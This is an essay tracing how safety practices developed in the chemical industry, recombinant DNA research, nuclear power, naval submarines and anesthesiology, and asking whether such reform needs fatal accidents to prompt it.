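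ICI had been slow to see that it had a problem. It usually measured safety by the number of injuries that kept people off work, which were mostly falls and accidents with hand tools, and that number was good. But its fatal accident rate for fires, explosions and toxic leaks rose from about 1.4 in 1960 to 4 in 1969. This rate is the number of deaths per 100 million working hours, roughly the hours a thousand people work over their whole careers. Kletz thought the main reason for the rise was probably a new generation of larger plants working at higher temperatures, where a leak did more harm. At the time, nobody had set out the figures in this form, and each division treated its first big fire as an isolated event. Engineers fixed the immediate technical fault. A second fire raised a few doubts, and a third made it clear that something was fundamentally wrong.

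Kletz left falls and hard hats to the existing safety officers. He estimated the risk of death in each hazardous job and worked on the worst first, using a procedure that the UK Atomic Energy Authority had already developed. He soon saw its main weakness, which was that people could calculate one risk ever more precisely while missing a larger one. So he promoted HAZOP as the way to find the hazards. He also hired two auditors to inspect thoroughly rather than glance at everything. They watched workers test every alarm and checked whether maintenance crews took the precautions on their permits.

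Nearly every week Kletz held a half-day discussion with 12 to 20 managers and engineers. He briefly described an accident, showed slides of the damage and let the group question him until they had worked out what happened. He answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, like a witness in a real investigation. The group then decided how to prevent a repetition. He believed people remembered recommendations better when they had come up with them. Over time, he wrote, the company's investigators paid more attention to design and management and were less inclined to tell operators to take more care.

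By the end of the 1970s the rate for process accidents had fallen to about 0.2, well below its 1960 level. Kletz was describing his own success, and there was no similar company without someone like him to compare with ICI. However, deaths from other causes fell much less over the same decade, as one would expect if the work on process safety had caused the drop in process accidents.

ICI created Kletz's job in response to deaths, and the board supported him because of them. But his methods came from ICI's own design reviews and from the nuclear industry.

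### Flixborough turns a company's method into an industry's

ICI shared its methods. In 1968 Kletz began a monthly safety newsletter for about 30 colleagues, and by the time he retired it had several thousand readers, many of them at other companies. In his *Safety Newsletter Introduction*, Kletz explained why ICI let him publicize its mistakes. The company felt a moral duty, received useful reports in return, and knew that the public judged the chemical industry as a whole. It also spent a great deal on safety and hoped to encourage its competitors to spend as much. He could print embarrassing stories because he left out where they had happened.

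Even so, nobody offered a course in HAZOP outside ICI until 1974. On Saturday 1 June that year, a chemical plant at Flixborough in north Lincolnshire exploded, killing 28 people and injuring 36 on the site. A former trainee told Chemistry World that the death toll might have approached 200 on a weekday.

The plant made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon, and passed hot, flammable cyclohexane through a row of six reactors. Two months before the explosion, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and connected the fourth and sixth with a temporary bent pipe, but nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it. The pipe gave way and released a huge cloud of vapor, which ignited.

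A HAZOP of the original design might not have prevented the disaster, because the fatal pipe was not in it. The plant lacked management of change, the rule that someone qualified must study any alteration before workers make it. Kletz's group had already seen the need for such a rule, but he wrote that Flixborough made it more urgent. The company had also not yet replaced the works engineer, who had left earlier that year, so no qualified mechanical engineer on the site was in a position to question the pipe. Kletz (2003) observed in *The Management of Organisational Change* that the industry took several decades to realize that it should study changes in staff and structure as carefully as changes in pipework.

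Shortly after the explosion, ICI's experts taught the first HAZOP course outside the company, through the Institution of Chemical Engineers, and it was full. That December the institution launched a bulletin of anonymous accident reports. IChemE's *Historical note* records that the first issue came mainly from Kletz's newsletters. The Chemical Industries Association published a guide to HAZOP in 1977. The knowledge had been available within ICI for a decade, and the disaster gave other companies a reason to want it.

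Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law in 1974, two months after Flixborough, but its origins were earlier. TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* shows that the general toll of injuries and disease at work prompted a government inquiry, which reported in 1972 and led to the act.

Kletz thought the official investigation into Flixborough had missed the most important lesson. Each pass through the reactors converted only about 6 percent of the cyclohexane, so the plant had to keep several hundred tonnes of flammable liquid in circulation. A more efficient process would have needed much less, and the explosion would have been smaller. He published this argument in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The approach, now called inherently safer design, removes hazards instead of adding equipment to control them. He found it much harder to win support for this than for HAZOP,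 perhaps because it means changing the basic process design, which a HAZOP can leave alone.

### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product. No one died at the time. About 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. The authorities evacuated more than 700 residents and slaughtered tens of thousands of animals to keep the poison out of the food supply. In 1982 the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which required companies with large quantities of dangerous substances to identify their major hazards, report on how they controlled them and prepare for emergencies. People living nearby also had to be told what to do in an accident.

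The directive looks like reform without a death only if one considers Seveso alone. European lawmakers also had Flixborough in mind, and TU Delft lists other recent disasters on the continent. An explosion at Beek in the Netherlands killed 14 people in 1975, and a tanker of liquefied gas killed 217 at a Spanish campsite in 1978. The directive was still named after Seveso, where nobody died, probably because the cloud drifted over people's homes and frightened them about their children's health, whereas most victims of chemical accidents had been employees. If so, lawmakers can care as much about who is in danger as about how many die.

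On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the reaction sent a cloud of toxic gas over the city. It remains the deadliest industrial accident in history by any count. Klein gives the number of deaths as about 2,000, while TU Delft puts it between 15,000 and 20,000. Much of the difference depends on whether the count includes people who died of their injuries in later years.

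The plant was storing methyl isocyanate, which was only an intermediate in making the final product. Kletz's advice to keep as little of such materials as possible had been in print for six years, but he doubted that anyone responsible at Union Carbide had heard of it. DuPont also used methyl isocyanate to make an insecticide. After Bhopal, its chemists quickly developed a process that made the substance inside the reactor and consumed it at once, so the company no longer had to ship or store it. Klein does not suggest that they needed a scientific discovery to do this, and they had lacked a strong enough reason to do it before Bhopal.

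Bhopal also changed institutions in the United States, where Union Carbide had its headquarters and made methyl isocyanate at a plant in West Virginia. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, through which companies pooled their knowledge and published common guidelines. Legislation took longer. In October 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, and the following year Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to issue a process safety rule, which it did in February 1992.

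The rule applies to sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. As the National Research Council explains, a company must analyze the hazards of each process by a recognized method, and the rule names HAZOP as one. The analysis has to cover past incidents, the consequences if safeguards fail and how people might make mistakes. Employees must take part, and the company must repeat the analysis from time to time. The rule thus legally required American employers to do something like what Gee's team had done voluntarily nearly thirty years before.

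Deaths helped spread good practice, but so did instruments that made it easier. In the early 1970s, a group at ICI began to study how chemical reactions run out of control. According to C&I, few chemists adopted the group's methods until the late 1980s, when manufacturers began to sell automated instruments for measuring the heat of a reaction.

### Texas City and the wrong statistics

According to *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture* (2006), the major chemical producers all had very similar safety procedures by then. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery suggests that such procedures can do little to guarantee safety.

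The American process safety rule had been in force for 13 years when, on 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured into a vent stack that opened to the air, spilled out of the top and formed a cloud of vapor, which exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and about 180 were injured.

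BP commissioned an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had wrongly taken falling personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. ICI had made the same mistake in the 1960s.

Injury rates are a poor measure of explosion risk because falls and explosions have different causes and very different frequencies. A large refinery has enough minor injuries each year for managers to see whether they are becoming less common, but preventing falls with better handrails doesn't prevent an explosion caused by a faulty level gauge. Explosions themselves are too rare to serve as a measure. If a well-run plant has a 1 in 500 chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 50 chance, the good plant will go ten years without an explosion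 98 percent of the time, and the bad one 82 percent of the time. Ten years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence that a plant is well run. The panel wanted BP to track more frequent warning signs related directly to process safety, such as leaks and overdue inspections.

Long quiet periods also encourage the complacency that Hudson warned of. Two years after Texas City, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2007) described how staff may then leave protective equipment unmaintained or change procedures without understanding the consequences.

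### Why organizations forget

Kletz thought that even organizations that have had a catastrophe soon lose what they learned from it. When he looked into ICI's accidents of the 1960s, he found that many closely resembled others from ten or more years earlier. The company had investigated the earlier accidents, made changes and filed the reports. The people involved remembered, but most of them moved on within ten years, and their successors did not read old files. In his view, individuals learn from a death, but the organization keeps the lesson only if someone goes on teaching it. Later researchers have tried to measure how quickly such lessons fade.

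Some of Kletz's own reforms gradually lapsed too after he retired. ICI gave its staff a great deal of freedom, which had let him start things without permission but also let others stop doing them. His successor kept the newsletter going for 18 months and then retired, and ICI did not continue it. In *Accidents of the Next 15 Years?*, Kletz (2008) wrote that most of the incidents in the old newsletters were still recurring. ICI's fatal accident rate stayed low for a number of years after 1982, but the company later sold its big chemical plants, so nobody can tell how long the improvement lasted.

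DuPont had a longer safety tradition, but a toxic gas leak still killed four workers at its plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014.

A costly start-up, rather than a famous disaster, prompted chemical engineers to work out how to look for hazards. But other companies adopted HAZOP in large numbers only after Flixborough, and American law did not require a systematic hazard study until after Bhopal and Pasadena. Chemical plant accidents had killed people long before the 1960s, so this history cannot show that a field with no deaths would have done the same. It is strong evidence that a disaster is not enough to make a safety culture mature, because Texas City came after all these disasters, at a company that had every opportunity to learn from them.

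## Genetic engineering in 1975 and nuclear power in 1979: reform without a death

In 1974, leading biologists halted some of their own experiments in recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, although the research had harmed nobody. American nuclear utilities changed how they ran their plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. If either field really reformed without deaths to prompt it, a safety culture can mature without them.

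### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and in June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg consulted colleagues for several months and then postponed the experiment.

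Berg also helped organize a January 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The biologists there knew of no deaths from this research, but they argued about how many would be acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

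That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it much easier to splice DNA from different organisms. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, the remaining participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the letter.

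The academy asked Berg to lead the study. In July 1974 his committee called on scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee could not enforce this, and some biologists resented it. Compliance was still universal, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of the episode as a precedent for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. One supplier enclosed a notice with its enzymes forbidding buyers to use them for the deferred experiments.

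### The 1975 meeting

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists, and the rest were journalists and a few lawyers. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would become law. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

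Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. The biologists no longer had to choose between banning the research and permitting it.

On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened his audience by explaining how the courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and that the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories. The organizers spent the night writing a statement, and when Berg put it to a vote the next day, only four or five people opposed it. A day later, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

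### Matching the containment to the experiment

The statement combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses organisms too weak to survive outside it. The table, based on Peterson's account, gives examples from each level.

| Level | Typical experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | None |
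| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Mechanical pipettes, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a mist | Safer organisms as they become available |
| Moderate | Inserting DNA from monkeys or other primates | Gloves, filters, air pressure that draws air into the room | Organisms with an impaired ability to multiply outside |
| High | Some work with highly dangerous microbes | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested organisms that grow only in the laboratory |

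Suppose a biologist wants to copy a frog gene in *E. coli*. Frogs and bacteria do not normally exchange genes, so the experiment needs low containment. A monkey gene would need moderate containment, because monkey DNA might contain a hidden virus, and viruses pass more easily between closely related species. The statement also said that nobody should yet do certain experiments, even in the best laboratories.

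Even the low level required researchers to change their habits. Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists and knew little about handling germs. Fredrickson describes them working with viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a plug of cotton between the culture and their mouths.

Biological containment had the advantage of working even when someone made a mistake. NIH's formal guidelines, issued in June 1976, graded weakened strains of *E. coli*. In the middle grade, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated the outside world. A milliliter of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about ten survivors, and a ten-liter spill would leave about 100,000. This helps explain why the Asilomar statement ruled out growing potentially harmful recombinants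 in volumes of ten liters or more. According to Grace, the weakened strains later proved hardier than biologists had believed.

In July 1975 the advisory committee circulated draft guidelines that many biologists thought weakened the Asilomar agreement. Berg objected, nearly fifty others signed a letter of protest, and the committee tightened the rules that December. NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but researchers who broke the rules risked losing their grants. The government later said it would approve drugs made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

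NIH scientists also tested the fear that had led Pollack to telephone Berg. They inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-containment laboratory. The mice did not become infected. Like a HAZOP, the experiment let researchers study a possible accident without waiting for one to happen.

### What made agreement possible

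Grace found several conditions that favored agreement. Many of the field's most respected scientists led the effort, and the field was small enough for social pressure to work. The organizers kept to scientific questions and excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people. Scientists could already do the experiments with existing equipment, so the danger was concrete even though nobody could estimate its probability. Companies, which the guidelines did not bind, followed them more rigorously than most universities did, perhaps because companies had more money for safety.

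Self-interest also helped, because many of those at Asilomar hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from doing it. This gave them a reason to act early, but also to appear more in control than they were. Scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalized his concerns away if they had affected his own work.

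The organizers invited few experts in public health or the environment. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss the letter. But in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked a board made up mostly of ordinary citizens to study the research, and then passed containment rules stricter than NIH's.

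### Whether Asilomar is a real counterexample

Recombinant DNA had killed nobody, but people had died from other laboratory infections. In 1971, Berg went to NIH to ask virologists about SV40 and visited a building dedicated to scientists who had died of diseases they caught at work. In March 1973, a technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory and passed it to people outside, two of whom died. Peterson reports that the outbreak made the British public especially supportive of the moratorium.

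Genetic engineers adopted strict precautions before their work had killed anyone. They borrowed methods from people who worked with dangerous germs and applied them to a hazard that was still hypothetical. If genetic engineering is considered a branch of microbiology rather than a field of its own, however, these precautions came after many deaths in the field.

The hazard was also far smaller than the biologists feared. A workshop in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not start an epidemic, and Grace judges that the dangers were close to nonexistent. The absence of deaths since 1975 is therefore almost no evidence that the precautions worked. The episode is still evidence that people can act before anyone dies, because the biologists had to act on what they knew in 1974. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, argued in his foreword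 to Fredrickson's memoir that they had no firm basis then for estimating the risk.

However, Walters estimated that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most, so Asilomar does not show that a field would make a much larger sacrifice. Grace doubts that the participants would have stopped a large part of their science if it had looked moderately dangerous but nobody had strong proof.

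Grace also gives an example of how little good precautions may achieve against an extreme hazard. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures prevent half of them, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they only delay the destruction by about a month.

According to Peterson's chronology, NIH relaxed some rules in 1978 and by January 1980 allowed most experiments at the minimal level. The biologists had said from the beginning that they expected to revise the rules as evidence came in, so this differed from the forgetting that Trevor Kletz saw at ICI.

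### Jesse Gelsinger

The same committee later took on gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients to treat disease, and its record there is worse. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission, and NIH restricted his grants as a penalty. The committee began reviewing proposed trials in the mid-1980s, and doctors performed the first authorized human gene transfer in 1990. By 1996 the head of NIH wanted to abolish the committee, but opposition from biologists and others helped save it in a reduced role.

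In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder that kept his body from clearing ammonia properly, but diet and drugs controlled it. Doctors infused him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

The Food and Drug Administration found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The trial's leader also had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit from the research. NIH then asked other researchers using similar viruses for their records of serious adverse events. They produced records of 691. NIH rules had required them to report these events, but they had reported only 39. Many of the events probably came from the patients' illnesses, but the committee could not study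 the unreported ones.

The biologists of 1975 concentrated on keeping organisms in the laboratory, whereas gene therapy deliberately puts them into people. Gelsinger's death is consistent with the claim that the earlier reform came without a death, but it shows that an early reform can fail to carry over when a field changes its methods, attracts more money and gains new practitioners. The government tightened monitoring of gene therapy trials after he died.

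### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted.

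The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody died. But the accident ruined an expensive new reactor, and the cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the industry had become complacent. Plants had run for years without evidence of harm to the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. The commission wanted the industry to treat nuclear power as inherently dangerous and to keep asking whether its precautions were sufficient.

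The commission had an example of this complacency from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. By March 1979 the company had still not sent its customers new instructions.

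The industry had therefore learned what it needed to know from a near miss, but did not act on it. The accident that led to reform killed nobody, but it was costly, public and frightening. This counts against the idea that reform requires deaths, but knowing about a near miss may not be enough to bring it about.

### How the utilities policed one another

Utilities began planning their response within weeks. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects members' plants and spreads good practice. The chairman of its board, William Lee, explained its purpose to federal regulators in March 1980. In that meeting, transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), he admitted that the industry had equated safety with complying with regulations, which made it calculative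 in Hudson's terms.

INPO's inspectors were to be people who had run reactors. They would compare a plant's management, procedures, training, maintenance, emergency planning and equipment condition with what INPO called "benchmarks of excellence". Some inspectors would be on loan from other utilities for a year or two and would see how several plants worked, so their employers could learn from the inspections as well as the plants' owners.

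INPO had no legal authority, so it relied partly on embarrassment to influence utilities. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst at a closed session each year. The executive whose plant comes last is there with the peers who best understand what that ranking means.

Insurance gave members a financial reason to cooperate. A utility that loses a reactor must buy electricity elsewhere, and after Three Mile Island the industry formed a company to insure against that cost. Lee told the regulators that INPO would eventually certify which plants were eligible. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of government nuclear regulators, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal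 law on nuclear liability, led the utilities to cooperate by making them insure one another. This was probably a minor reason, because in 1979 the law limited each owner's contribution to $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, far less than the owner would lose if public anger closed its own plant.

The fear of such a closure may have been INPO's greatest source of influence. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who published a history of the institute in 1994, called the utilities "hostages of each other". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because they recognized that the actions of any one of them affected them all. This gave nuclear executives a reason to care about plants they did not own, much as having his family live beside his mills gave Du Pont a reason to keep them safe.

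The inspections are private, which encourages candor but means that the public has to take much of INPO's work on trust.

### Whether the plants improved

American reactors began to run much better. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that they ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident, and that by 2010 the industry's capacity factor (the share of its maximum possible output that it produced) had exceeded 90 percent for three years. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's effects and concluded that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

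Output is a commercial measure, but it has some bearing on safety. An unexpected shutdown means something has gone wrong, and operators and emergency equipment can then fail, as they did at Three Mile Island. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because regulators also imposed many new requirements after 1979, utilities gained experience, and some sold their plants to specialist operators. The country has had no comparable accident since, but core meltdowns are so rare that a few decades without one is weaker evidence of improved safety than the drop in shutdowns.

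Another warning came in 2002, when workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin metal lining to hold back the pressurized water. The leak had gone on for years. The plant's operator, an INPO member, had overlooked this obvious hazard despite INPO's peer inspections and the government's own.

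Few people who remember why the utilities founded INPO are still in the industry, and companies that entered after 1979 are less convinced of its value. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a framework developed for larger plants, though another company hoped to join within the year. Meanwhile, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for fewer government inspections. If the newer companies stay out, regulators could relax their oversight because of a culture that some of the industry does not share.

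### Earlier reactor deaths

On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were preparing to restart SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho. One of them had to lift the central control rod about four inches by hand to reconnect it to its machinery, but he lifted it about twenty. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, and the water around the core turned to steam and threw the whole vessel upward. All three men died. Nobody knows why he lifted the rod so far, but the design allowed a single rod to start a runaway reaction, and the rods had been sticking for months. The accident strengthened the case for a rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out.

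Power companies therefore had the lessons of a fatal reactor accident long before 1979. Their reform counts as coming before a death only if military and experimental reactors are excluded from the field. But SL-1 does little to explain why the reform came when it did. The industry grew complacent in the 18 years after that accident, and Lee's account of why the utilities founded INPO began with Three Mile Island.

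### Rickover's reactors and the loss of the *Thresher*

INPO's first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had learned his standards in a stricter organization, the US Navy's reactor program. He had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear submarine, and had served under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982. Rickover controlled reactor design and crew training. He interviewed officers himself before admitting them to the program, had them practice on working reactors ashore, and expected ships to report problems directly to his office. No reactor accident has killed anyone aboard an American nuclear ship.

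*A Comparative Review of Safety Cultures* (Patankar, Bigda-Peyton and colleagues, 2005) found very few documented cases of organizations that had a strong safety culture from the start. Rickover's program is a plausible example. It was not wholly independent of earlier deaths, since two scientists at Los Alamos had received fatal doses of radiation from runaway reactions in 1945 and 1946. But Rickover acted without waiting for a fatal accident in his own reactors. He also had more authority over his field than anyone at the Alpine Club or Asilomar had over theirs.

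His authority did not extend to the whole submarine. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room and that the spray had disabled electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. Without propulsion, the crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture probably froze in the air lines and blocked them.

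The shipyard had a warning before the voyage, when workers used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints and found about 14 percent of them substandard. They did not test most of the rest. The submarine's reactor was built under Rickover's rules, but its seawater pipes had to meet a looser standard. Rickover told Congress that the loss reflected the Navy's whole approach to designing, building and inspecting ships. His own program also needed to improve, because its procedures had made restarting a reactor slow, and it later shortened them.

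Within the year the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program covering every part that keeps the sea out of a submarine or helps the crew surface after flooding. For each part, the builders must keep records proving that they used the right material, installed the part correctly and tested it. If the proof is missing, the Navy treats the part as defective even if it looks sound. Auditors check the work, and staff study the 1963 loss of the *Thresher* in their annual training, so the lesson doesn't depend on people who remember it.

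Deaths clearly prompted SUBSAFE, but the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and the earlier losses had not led to anything as thorough. SUBSAFE has now run for more than sixty years, whereas Patankar and colleagues found that most programs to change a safety culture stalled within about five. The Navy has lost one submarine since SUBSAFE began, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not received SUBSAFE certification.

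## Anesthesiology: 130 years of deaths, then rapid reform from 1978

The US Navy reformed within a year of losing the *Thresher*. Anesthesia killed many more people than that accident did, but one at a time and in different hospitals, and doctors took more than a century to organize to prevent these deaths.

William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave the first successful public demonstration of ether anesthesia on 16 October 1846. On 28 January 1848, Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, inhaled chloroform from a cloth so that a doctor could remove her toenail. Gravenstein (1999), in *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia*, recounts that she kicked, sputtered and died within about two minutes. The doctor could do little more to monitor her than watch her and perhaps feel her pulse.

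More deaths soon followed. In *On the Administration of Chloroform* (1851), John Snow, a London physician who specialized in anesthesia, listed fatal cases from England, France, India and elsewhere, most of them in operations on toes, fingers or teeth. He noticed that in nearly every case someone had given the chloroform on a handkerchief rather than through an inhaler, and he believed patients died because they took in the drug too quickly. James Simpson, who had introduced chloroform, came to disagree. In *Administration of Anæsthetics* (1895), Richardson wrote that the two views had led to "a kind of fixed battle" and counted 48 recorded deaths from anesthetics in the past year, 37 of them before the surgeon had begun to operate.

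Many surgeons did not think deaths from anesthesia were a problem. In 1867 an American doctor named Andrews asked London surgeons how often chloroform killed. He complained in a letter, reprinted in *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform* (1867), that most had settled into the "comfortable delusion" that the risk was scarcely worth considering. One told him chloroform was safer than a railroad journey. They relied on a handbook's estimate of one death in 17,000. When German surgeons pooled their records for 1893, they found 20 deaths in 51,846 anesthetics, or about one in 2,600, according to the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (1895).

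Doctors did change some methods. By 1876 most large British hospitals had switched from chloroform to ether for everyone except infants and the old. Yet Jacob (1881), in *The Chloroform Death-Bill for Twelve Months*, found 25 recorded chloroform deaths in a single year and suspected many others that it was "convenient and possible to say nothing about". Doctors argued mostly about which drug to use and how fast to give it, and no one regularly collected and studied the mistakes.

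### The deaths of the 1950s

The best early measurement of the problem was Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954), which reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. Beecher and Todd attributed one death to anesthesia for every 1,560 patients. They estimated that anesthesia killed 2.4 times as many Americans as polio did in 1952, and they urged doctors to treat these deaths as a major public health problem.

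The public raised large sums to fight polio, but as Gravenstein notes, there was no outcry about anesthesia. Within the profession, a Baltimore committee did examine 1,024 deaths that followed operations between 1953 and 1959. *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, 1960) reported that anesthesia was the main cause of 6.3 percent of them and contributed to another 12.9 percent. Errors in preparing the patient and choosing the drug accounted for about a quarter of these. But nearly twenty more years passed before anyone systematically studied how such errors happened.

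Doctors had a ready excuse for deaths, which explains the delay better than rarity does. According to *A Tribute to Ellison C. (Jeep) Pierce, Jr., MD* (Eichhorn and Cooper, 2011), when a patient died on the operating table in the 1950s, the family was simply told that the patient could not tolerate the anesthesia. Like the early climbers' talk of rashness, this explanation didn't point to anything that others could do differently. Rarity can't fully explain the delay because an anesthetist who treated 800 patients a year at the death rate Beecher and Todd found would have lost one about every two years.

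Anesthesia did get safer in some ways in the meantime. Manufacturers developed fittings that prevented anyone from attaching a cylinder of the wrong gas, and Gravenstein observes that they often made such improvements without urging from doctors. But anesthesiologists still lacked a mature safety culture.

### Cooper counts the mistakes that did no harm

Jeffrey Cooper was an engineer in the anesthesia department of Massachusetts General Hospital. He later wrote in *The APSF* (Cooper, 2007) that his eye "had not been trained to accept the normalcy" of how anesthesiologists worked. A young anesthesiologist took him into operating rooms and pointed out what was wrong with accepted practices.

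In the 1970s Cooper and his colleagues adapted a method used to study aviation accidents. They collected critical incidents, meaning errors or equipment failures that led, or could have led, to harm. In 47 interviews, staff and resident anesthesiologists at one urban teaching hospital described preventable mishaps they remembered. The researchers kept an incident only if an anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or equipment had clearly malfunctioned. This left 359 incidents, ranging from a faulty instrument to a disconnected hose that killed the patient. The researchers recorded 23 kinds of detail about the incidents and used a computer to look for patterns.

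The results appeared as *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978). Human error played a part in 82 percent of the incidents, and outright equipment failure accounted for only 14 percent. The most common incident was a disconnection in the breathing circuit, the hoses that carry gas between the machine and the patient. Next came accidental changes to the flow of gas, swapped syringes and trouble with the gas supply. The rest of the ten commonest were:

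- a disconnected intravenous line
- a faulty laryngoscope, the lighted blade that anesthetists use to see into the throat
- a breathing tube taken out too early
- a breathing circuit connected wrongly
- too little blood or other fluid in the patient's circulation
- a breathing tube that moved out of place

The study also found that badly designed equipment contributed to many of the human errors, as did inexperience, unfamiliar machines, poor communication, haste and distraction. Telling anesthetists to be more careful would not have addressed all of these causes. For example, an anesthetist who means to turn off another gas is more likely to turn off the oxygen by mistake if the two knobs feel the same. Manufacturers can make the knobs feel different and build machines that will not deliver a mixture with too little oxygen.

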